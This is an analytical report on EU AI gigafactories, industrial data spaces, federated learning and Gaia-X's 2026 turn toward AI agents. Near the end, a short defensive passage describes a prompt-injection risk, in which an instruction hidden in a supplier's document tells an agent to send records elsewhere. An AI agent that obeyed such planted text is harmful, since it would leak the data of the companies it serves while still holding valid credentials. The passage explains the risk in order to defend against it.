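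The experts Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou brought together in Amsterdam in March 2026 were just as doubtful. They saw no convincing business case, and one questioned whether many European start-ups want to develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on. Without a few very large customers, gigafactories would have to rely on many smaller jobs, such as training specialised industrial models. They would then compete with "neoclouds", companies like CoreWeave that already rent out AI chips by the hour. An expert quoted by Science|Business found it unclear whether gigafactories could be as flexible.

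The Commission argues that European companies want a kind of computing that the existing market does not provide. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told critics that the scheme was about "sovereign compute", located where European law fully protects data from foreign interference, Techzine reported. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, called access to computing on this scale "a strategic necessity" in a statement that Quartz (2026) quoted. The Commission also says that the gigafactories and the existing AI factories together would more than double the EU's AI computing capacity.

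Neither side has much hard evidence about demand. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* (2025) urged governments to ask for projected workloads and commitments from users before choosing sites. The tender does ask bidders to prove customer interest, for example with letters of intent or signed contracts. The bids should therefore be a better guide to demand than the 76 early proposals or expert opinion, provided evaluators give letters of intent much less weight than contracts.

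Some critics would change the purpose of the gigafactories. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2025) wanted them to work together as one cloud, and asked whether the same site should both train models and run them for users. Models can be trained wherever electricity is cheap and clean, but users may need a nearby data centre or better fibre connections to get quick answers. Leevi Saari, one of the Amsterdam experts, suggested a federated, open-source system in which gigafactories and other providers would pool their capacity, which is close to the early hopes for Gaia-X. Seven large sites would be a stronger basis for such a system than many small ones, but their operators would still have to agree on common interfaces, an agreement Gaia-X never secured.

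### American chips

Most of the money for computing equipment will probably go to American companies. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm so that consortia can get chips, Quartz reported. Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou object that the EU would be subsidising the companies it wants to depend on less. The tender encourages bidders to introduce European chips during the expansion but does not require them to. Its software terms are stricter, and bidders are expected to have a European-controlled set of cloud and AI programs running within four years of opening.

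Cytera (2026) argues in *Europe’s Gigafactory Miracle — or Mirage?* that Europe should support AI computing and not try to build a "semiconductor fortress". The EuroStack report, by contrast, called for European capacity at every layer.

There is a case for accepting foreign chips first. US authorities can use the CLOUD Act to order an American cloud provider to hand over customer data it controls, but Nvidia does not hold the data on a chip it has sold to a European operator. The remaining danger is that Washington might restrict new deliveries, which would matter a great deal because operators have to replace the equipment every few years.

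Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou also warn that chips bought now could be out of date before a site opens in 2028. The tender reduces this risk by letting consortia buy hardware later and expand in a second stage. The chips will still lose value afterwards, which is why Klaba strongly emphasizes early revenue.

### Hyperscalers as customers

The German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) asked EuroHPC JU in March to exclude consortia in which non-European hyperscalers had a dominant or controlling position. The tender partly does this. The company that leads a gigafactory must be under European control, and the operator must have its legal seat in the EU. Data from the core facility must stay in the EU under European law. Companies from other OECD countries, including the United States, can still join a consortium.

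Hyperscalers can also be "anchor customers", large, long-term tenants whose rent makes the project viable. They may run their part of the site themselves, and the services they sell from it may be exempt from the gigafactory's sovereignty conditions. If Microsoft rented a third of a gigafactory in Spain and sold AI services from it to a Spanish hospital, American authorities could still use a warrant to obtain the hospital's data, even though the building and its operator would be European. Regnier's promise of full protection would hold for the European operator's customers, but not necessarily for Microsoft's.

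EuroHPC JU keeps some safeguards. The operator must screen end users across the whole site, including a hyperscaler's, and a public body must approve contracts with foreign entities that might threaten European security. Bidders who start with a few big customers also need a timetable for attracting a wider range of European customers. Open Future accepts that the tender recognises the risk, but points out that the firms with enough demand to fill a gigafactory will probably include the companies whose dominance Europe wants to reduce.

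The problem resembles the one in Gaia-X, where smaller companies complained of the American hyperscalers' influence in the committees. In a gigafactory, however, the hyperscalers' influence would come from the rent they pay. An operator that earns half its income from Amazon would find it hard to refuse Amazon's wishes, whatever the ownership rules require.

### The cloud law

The same pressure exists in ordinary data centres. Many belong to companies that rent space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. According to Open Future, the Commission's impact assessment for its Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) found that these companies often lease new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because such contracts bring a faster return.

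CADA is meant to expand data centres and define grades of sovereign cloud. New data centres alone would do little to bring European providers closer to the Commission's 30 percent target, since Amazon could rent the space. The grades would have to contribute more, by helping public buyers tell which services are free of foreign control.

Grades set in EU law, like the official certificate that the EuroStack campaign wanted, could have more influence than Gaia-X's labels. Their effect would depend on how many buyers were required to ask for the higher grades and on who checked the providers' claims. Even if a gigafactory were sovereign, buyers would still have to examine each service sold from it.

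### The bids

EuroHPC JU originally set 12 November 2026 as the deadline for both sizes of site. On 22 October, three weeks before that deadline, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that Brussels had moved it to 3 December after receiving no bids. Consortia preparing bids for projects worth billions have little reason to submit early, so the lack of bids by then proves little.

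On 5 November, EuroHPC JU again moved the deadline for the medium-scale sites, to 4 February 2027, but left the large-scale deadline at 3 December. Its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that national governments needed time to complete their budget procedures and commit money. The bids depend on these funds, which some governments had not yet secured.

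Industry also had doubts. On 30 November the news outlet Rapporteur published *Is industry falling out of love with the EU's AI gigafactories?*, based on conversations with three people helping to prepare bids. According to a summary in RT en Español's *El tropiezo de la UE en un frente* (2026), their main worry was that very few customers want to rent computing power to train their own models. They also complained of uncertain public funding, a rushed tender and specifications that were already obsolete. Construction of the gigafactories had not begun.

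RT is a Russian state outlet with an interest in publicizing European failures, and its three sources were anonymous. But the complaint about funding is correct, because only €1 billion of the EU's €5 billion is firm. The remark about obsolete specifications is harder to judge. It would be unfair if it referred to the H100, which serves only as a unit of comparison, but the minimum sizes may well seem small by the time the sites open.

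At least one new group still wanted to take part. Stan (2026) reported in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* that Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton announced a joint bid on 16 November. They plan to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden as one "federated" gigafactory under European governance. Under the tender's rules for cross-border projects, at least one site would have to grow to 75,000 H100 equivalents, so even this federation would need a very large data centre.

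## Shared industrial data for AI, and Gaia-X's change of course, 2025 to 2026

The people preparing gigafactory bids worried that few European companies want to train their own AI models. Many companies may have too little data of the right kind. A certain bearing might fail five times a year in a single factory, which is hardly enough to train a model to recognise the warning signs, but forty factories together would have about 200 failures. Gaia-X's leaders think data spaces can bring such records together. In a data space, organisations share data under agreed rules, but each keeps its own data and sets conditions on its use.

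### The argument from the Draghi report

Boris Otto directs a Fraunhofer software institute and sits on the boards of Gaia-X and the International Data Spaces Association. Hubert Tardieu formerly chaired the Gaia-X board. In *Data Sharing*, Otto and Tardieu (2025) responded to Mario Draghi's report. Draghi wanted Europe to develop specialised AI models for ten sectors, including cars, energy and farming, and to train them on data that companies would contribute freely. He also thought Gaia-X and similar alliances had achieved very little.

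Otto and Tardieu like the idea of sector models but do not believe companies will give their data away. Aircraft makers share data because they want to deliver more than 800 aircraft a year, and the nuclear industry because it wants to build a reactor in 70 months. Once companies have a data space that works for a supply-chain goal like these, they could then agree to train AI on the same data.

The European Commission has backed data spaces since its data strategy of February 2020, which planned them for sectors such as health, energy and manufacturing. It tied them more closely to AI in its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, which proposed "data labs" at the AI factories to collect data, partly from data spaces, and prepare it for developers. The Data Union Strategy of November 2025 made data for AI its main theme.

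Shared industrial data can close only part of the gap Draghi described, because that gap includes the American lead in foundation models. Large language models learn from trillions of words of text and computer code, so a million records of broken bearings would add almost nothing. The same records could be ideal for a small model that only predicts bearing failures. Otto and Tardieu implicitly accept this when they advise European AI companies to adapt open general models to particular industries. European manufacturers might then use AI better while still depending on whoever makes the general models.

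### How a parts maker shares its records

Suppose a parts maker in Stuttgart has ten years of records from its presses, with vibration, temperature and the date of every breakdown, and a software firm in Turin wants to use them to train a model that predicts breakdowns. The two companies could write a contract and build a data link themselves, but this becomes tedious when many companies are involved. Fifty companies that all wanted to exchange data with one another would need 1,225 links. Ahle (2026) contrasts such one-to-one exchanges with "many-to-many" data spaces in the slide deck *Digital Sovereignty*. In a data space, each company installs one standard program, called a connector.

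Each company proves its legal identity and its membership of the data space with signed digital credentials, like those behind Gaia-X's labels. The parts maker's connector checks the Turin firm's credentials before it shows the offer.

The parts maker lists its records in a catalogue, with conditions that software can read. These might allow only members to have the data, only for predictive maintenance, and only until the end of 2027. If the Turin firm accepts, both connectors store the agreement.

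**Transfer.** The parts maker's connector then issues a temporary access key, and the records travel directly from its storage to the Turin firm's. The Turin firm now has a copy, but no central platform keeps one.

To train the model, the Turin firm cuts the records into examples, each containing a day of measurements and whether the press broke down in the following week. The model predicts whether a breakdown followed, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers whenever the prediction is wrong. The firm then tests the model on presses it left out of the training.

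The parts maker can offer these records even if another company built the presses. Under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, the user of a connected machine can obtain and share the data it generates. The act gives users a right of access, not ownership, so Otto and Tardieu go too far when they write that the data belong to the machine's owner. The act also forbids the recipient from using the data to develop a competing machine.

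### What software can enforce

The parts maker's connector can turn away non-members and stop new transfers at the end of 2027. The Turin firm has declared that it will use the records for predictive maintenance, but the connector cannot check what the firm's engineers do with their copy.

The parts maker could keep more control by having the model trained on a closed system that it or a neutral company runs. The Turin firm would send in its training program and receive only the finished model. This costs more, and engineers find it harder to correct errors in data they cannot see.

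The connector is of no use after training. Each record has slightly changed the model's parameters, and nobody can simply remove those changes. Deleting the records does not change the model, so the only sure remedy is to retrain it without them. The contract determines whether the Turin firm may keep the model after 2027 or sell it to the parts maker's main competitor, and the parts maker can enforce those terms only if it learns of a breach. An agreement that covers only the data therefore omits the model, which is the more valuable part of the bargain.

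Companies can keep more control over their documents if they connect them to a language model without training it on them. In retrieval-augmented generation, which Otto and Tardieu list among the industrial uses of AI, software looks up relevant documents for each question and supplies them to the model. A company can keep its documents out of later answers by withdrawing them, provided nobody has kept copies.

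The terms of a data space do not stop the CLOUD Act from applying either. Otto and Tardieu acknowledge that many data-sharing groups run on non-European clouds and rely on regulation and common standards to protect their data.

### Training without moving the records

Federated learning avoids copying the factories' records. The Turin firm sends its model to each factory, and the factories train it on their own computers and send back only the updated model parameters. A coordinator averages these, giving more weight to factories with more records.

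For example, three factories have 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 records. After local training, the number that determines how much vibration counts is 0.4 at the first, 0.6 at the second and 0.9 at the third. The average, weighted by each factory's share of the records, is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.71. The coordinator sends this number back to all three factories, which continue training from it.

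Slow connections make it hard to train a large language model across small data centres, but they matter much less here. A failure-prediction model with a million four-byte parameters is a four-megabyte file, which an ordinary 100-megabit office connection can send in about a third of a second.

The factories still need to know who they are dealing with and to record vibration in the same units. They also have to trust the coordinator, because researchers have reconstructed training data from the numbers that participants send back. Encryption that shows the coordinator only the total makes this much harder. Federated learning does not determine who may use the finished model, so the contract matters as much as before.

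### Who uses data spaces

Catena-X, the car industry's data space, is the leading example of a working data space. Otto and Tardieu report that it has operated since October 2023 and call it a pioneer for the others. In October 2026, Deutsche Telekom said that its subsidiary T-Systems was helping Ford connect more than 70 suppliers worldwide. T-Systems sells this service and so has a reason to advertise the number, but that is few for a carmaker that buys directly from more than a thousand companies. The services T-Systems describes cover carbon footprints, company certificates and parts tracing, which are useful to a carmaker that has to account for its supply chain but do not involve training AI.

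Catena-X's members also have trouble understanding one another's data. According to Otto and Tardieu, data spaces began by agreeing on definitions separately for each use. One group might count a breakdown from when a press stops, and another from when a mechanic arrives. A model trained on both would learn from contradictory examples. Otto and Tardieu want to use language models to reconcile the definitions, and consider this necessary before companies can reuse their data widely for AI.

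Other projects are closer to the Stuttgart example. UNDERPIN is building a data space for manufacturers that covers predictive maintenance, according to *AIT treibt Aufbau zukunftsfähiger und souveräner Datenräume voran* (APA-OTS, 2026), a press release from the Austrian research institute AIT. AIT, which coordinates Austria's Gaia-X hub, says the country's data spaces are no longer just pilots, but it describes UNDERPIN in terms of its aims. RoX, another project, brings together robotics companies and research institutes that otherwise compete to work on shared foundations for AI robots. Deutsche Telekom says T-Systems provides a data space for RoX, built on the same open-source software as Catena-X, with one environment for testing and another for reliable operation.

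There is still little evidence that any of this produces better AI. Otto and Tardieu wrote in February 2025 that they knew of no productive case in which several companies had pooled their data to train or adapt a foundation model. Their statement carries some weight because they have strong reason to publicize such a case. It does not cover narrower models, which are the more natural use for machine records. Working data spaces of any kind were still rare when Ahle counted them in November 2025.

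### Who pays for them

Governments and the EU had committed about €1.74 billion to data spaces and related projects by early 2025, according to a Gaia-X table that Otto and Tardieu reproduce. Germany accounts for €421 million of this and Spain for €200 million. The total is a broad count that includes €240 million for Destination Earth, the EU's digital model of the planet, and €280 million for health data. It falls to about €1.2 billion without them. Part of the public money came from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, whose last payments are due by 31 December 2026.

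Public money does not guarantee that a data space will last. Agdatahub, a French farming data space, started in 2020, connected 85,000 farmers and had strong support from the farming unions. It closed in November 2024 because it could not cover its costs. BoostAeroSpace, which Airbus, Dassault, Safran and Thales use to buy parts, took almost eight years to become self-supporting. Otto and Tardieu expect the important new data spaces to break even on their main uses by the end of 2027 and to make industrial data available for reuse in 2028. Three years looks optimistic, because most of the companies involved are harder to coordinate than four large aircraft and defence firms.

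Gutiérrez, in *Europe's Digital Sovereignty*, an article for Gaia-X's own magazine, argues that companies keep industrial data to themselves because they often lack a trusted framework for sharing it. Agdatahub weakens this argument, because it offered farmers a trusted digital identity and attracted plenty of them but still had no workable way to earn money. Otto and Tardieu are more accurate in treating the technology as necessary and the economics as decisive. They compare some data spaces to a Ponzi scheme, because membership fees hide the losses only as long as new members keep joining. They wanted an early review to find out which data spaces would collapse without subsidies.

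Ahle took up the point in October, telling El Español (2026) that data spaces had to survive when public money ran out and that Europe could no longer be content with financing pilots. For the parts maker, this means somebody must eventually pay for the connector and the people who run the data space. The Turin firm might pay if better predictions bring in more than the records cost.

### Danube and Simpl

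Gaia-X launched version 3.0 of its Trust Framework, named Danube, at the Porto summit in November 2025 to make its technology easier to adopt. The new version lets industries and countries add their own requirements to the common ones, according to Daily Squib's *Gaia-X Enters “Season Two” of Data Spaces and Digital Ecosystems*. For instance, the car industry could demand a quality certificate from every supplier, and a Japanese data space could accept identity documents from a Japanese authority. By June 2026, the Danube platform included a "wizard" to help companies fill in their credentials.

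The Commission is funding its own open-source software, Simpl, which organisers of a data space can use to run a catalogue, admit members and manage access to data. Gaia-X concentrates on whether participants and services meet the rules, while Simpl concentrates on the daily running of the exchange. They overlap because both have to handle identity.

The Commission hoped that such tools would also connect the data spaces to one another. Thibault Kleiner, one of its directors, said in Porto that it was time to "scale up and federate our data spaces" to power AI, according to the European Commission's *Looking back at GAIA X Summit 2025* (2025). Without these links, the parts maker would have to join Catena-X to send records to a carmaker and a second data space to send them to a machine builder, perhaps with different credentials and data formats for each.

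Governments still wanted these links in April 2026. Robert Heinrich, a German official who had just become chair of Gaia-X's governmental advisory board, named "fragmentation-free interoperability" as a priority, along with economically viable data spaces and trustworthy AI. After its general assembly in June, Gaia-X (2026) also included interoperability between data spaces among its aims.

### The turn to AI agents

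Five months later, Gaia-X had a new chief executive. On 19 November, the first day of its summit in Vienna, El Español reported that the association was giving less priority to connecting data spaces and basing its future on AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. With the recovery funds running out, it would spend 2027 putting its existing technology into practical use and applying it to agents.

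Gaia-X presented the summit more as a continuation, advertising it as "Season 2.0 of Sovereign, Trusted AI & Data Ecosystems" and promising economic value and market adoption. About 400 people from more than 30 countries came, according to Leadersnet's *Gaia-X-Gipfel lockte 400 Teilnehmer aus über 30 Ländern nach Wien* (2026), and Austrian teams demonstrated data sharing in tourism, health and public administration. Gaia-X also presented its plans for 2027. Both accounts describe Gaia-X as concentrating on practical use, and they differ mainly over whether it gave something up to do so.

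Gaia-X's change of course probably made Otto and Tardieu's plan harder to carry out, because the plan depends on companies being able to reuse data beyond the purpose for which they first shared it. A company can still train a good model within one data space, but models that draw on a whole industry are harder to build if each data space keeps its own formats. But connecting data spaces has little value while only a few of them have regular users, so the new priorities may be sensible for an association with less money.

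Agents could use much of what Gaia-X has already built. Suppose the Turin firm gives an agent the job of collecting failure records from suppliers. Before handing any over, the parts maker's connector would need to establish several things:

- **Which agent it is:** the agent proves that it holds a secret key matching its credential.
- **Who is responsible for it:** the Turin firm has signed that credential, and the firm's own identity checks out.
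- **What it may do:** a second signed statement allows it, for example, to read press records for one month and spend up to €500, but not to accept new contract terms.
- **Whether the permission still holds:** the connector looks for an expiry date and checks that the firm has not withdrawn it.

If the agent hands part of the job to another agent, the second should receive no more authority than the first had. Both companies also need a record of each request so they can work out later who allowed what.

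These checks cannot show that the agent is doing what its owner wants. Someone might hide an instruction in a supplier's document that tells the agent to send the records elsewhere, and an agent that obeyed would still have valid credentials. Narrow permissions limit the damage, because an agent that can read only press records cannot leak the customer list.

Gaia-X also competes with common protocols that developers already use to connect agents to data and to one another, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent. These protocols can work with existing login and permission systems. Gaia-X's credentials could be added to them, and would be most useful where a company needs proof of an unfamiliar firm's legal identity or its compliance with European rules. An agent that works only with its owner's regular suppliers may never need the credentials.
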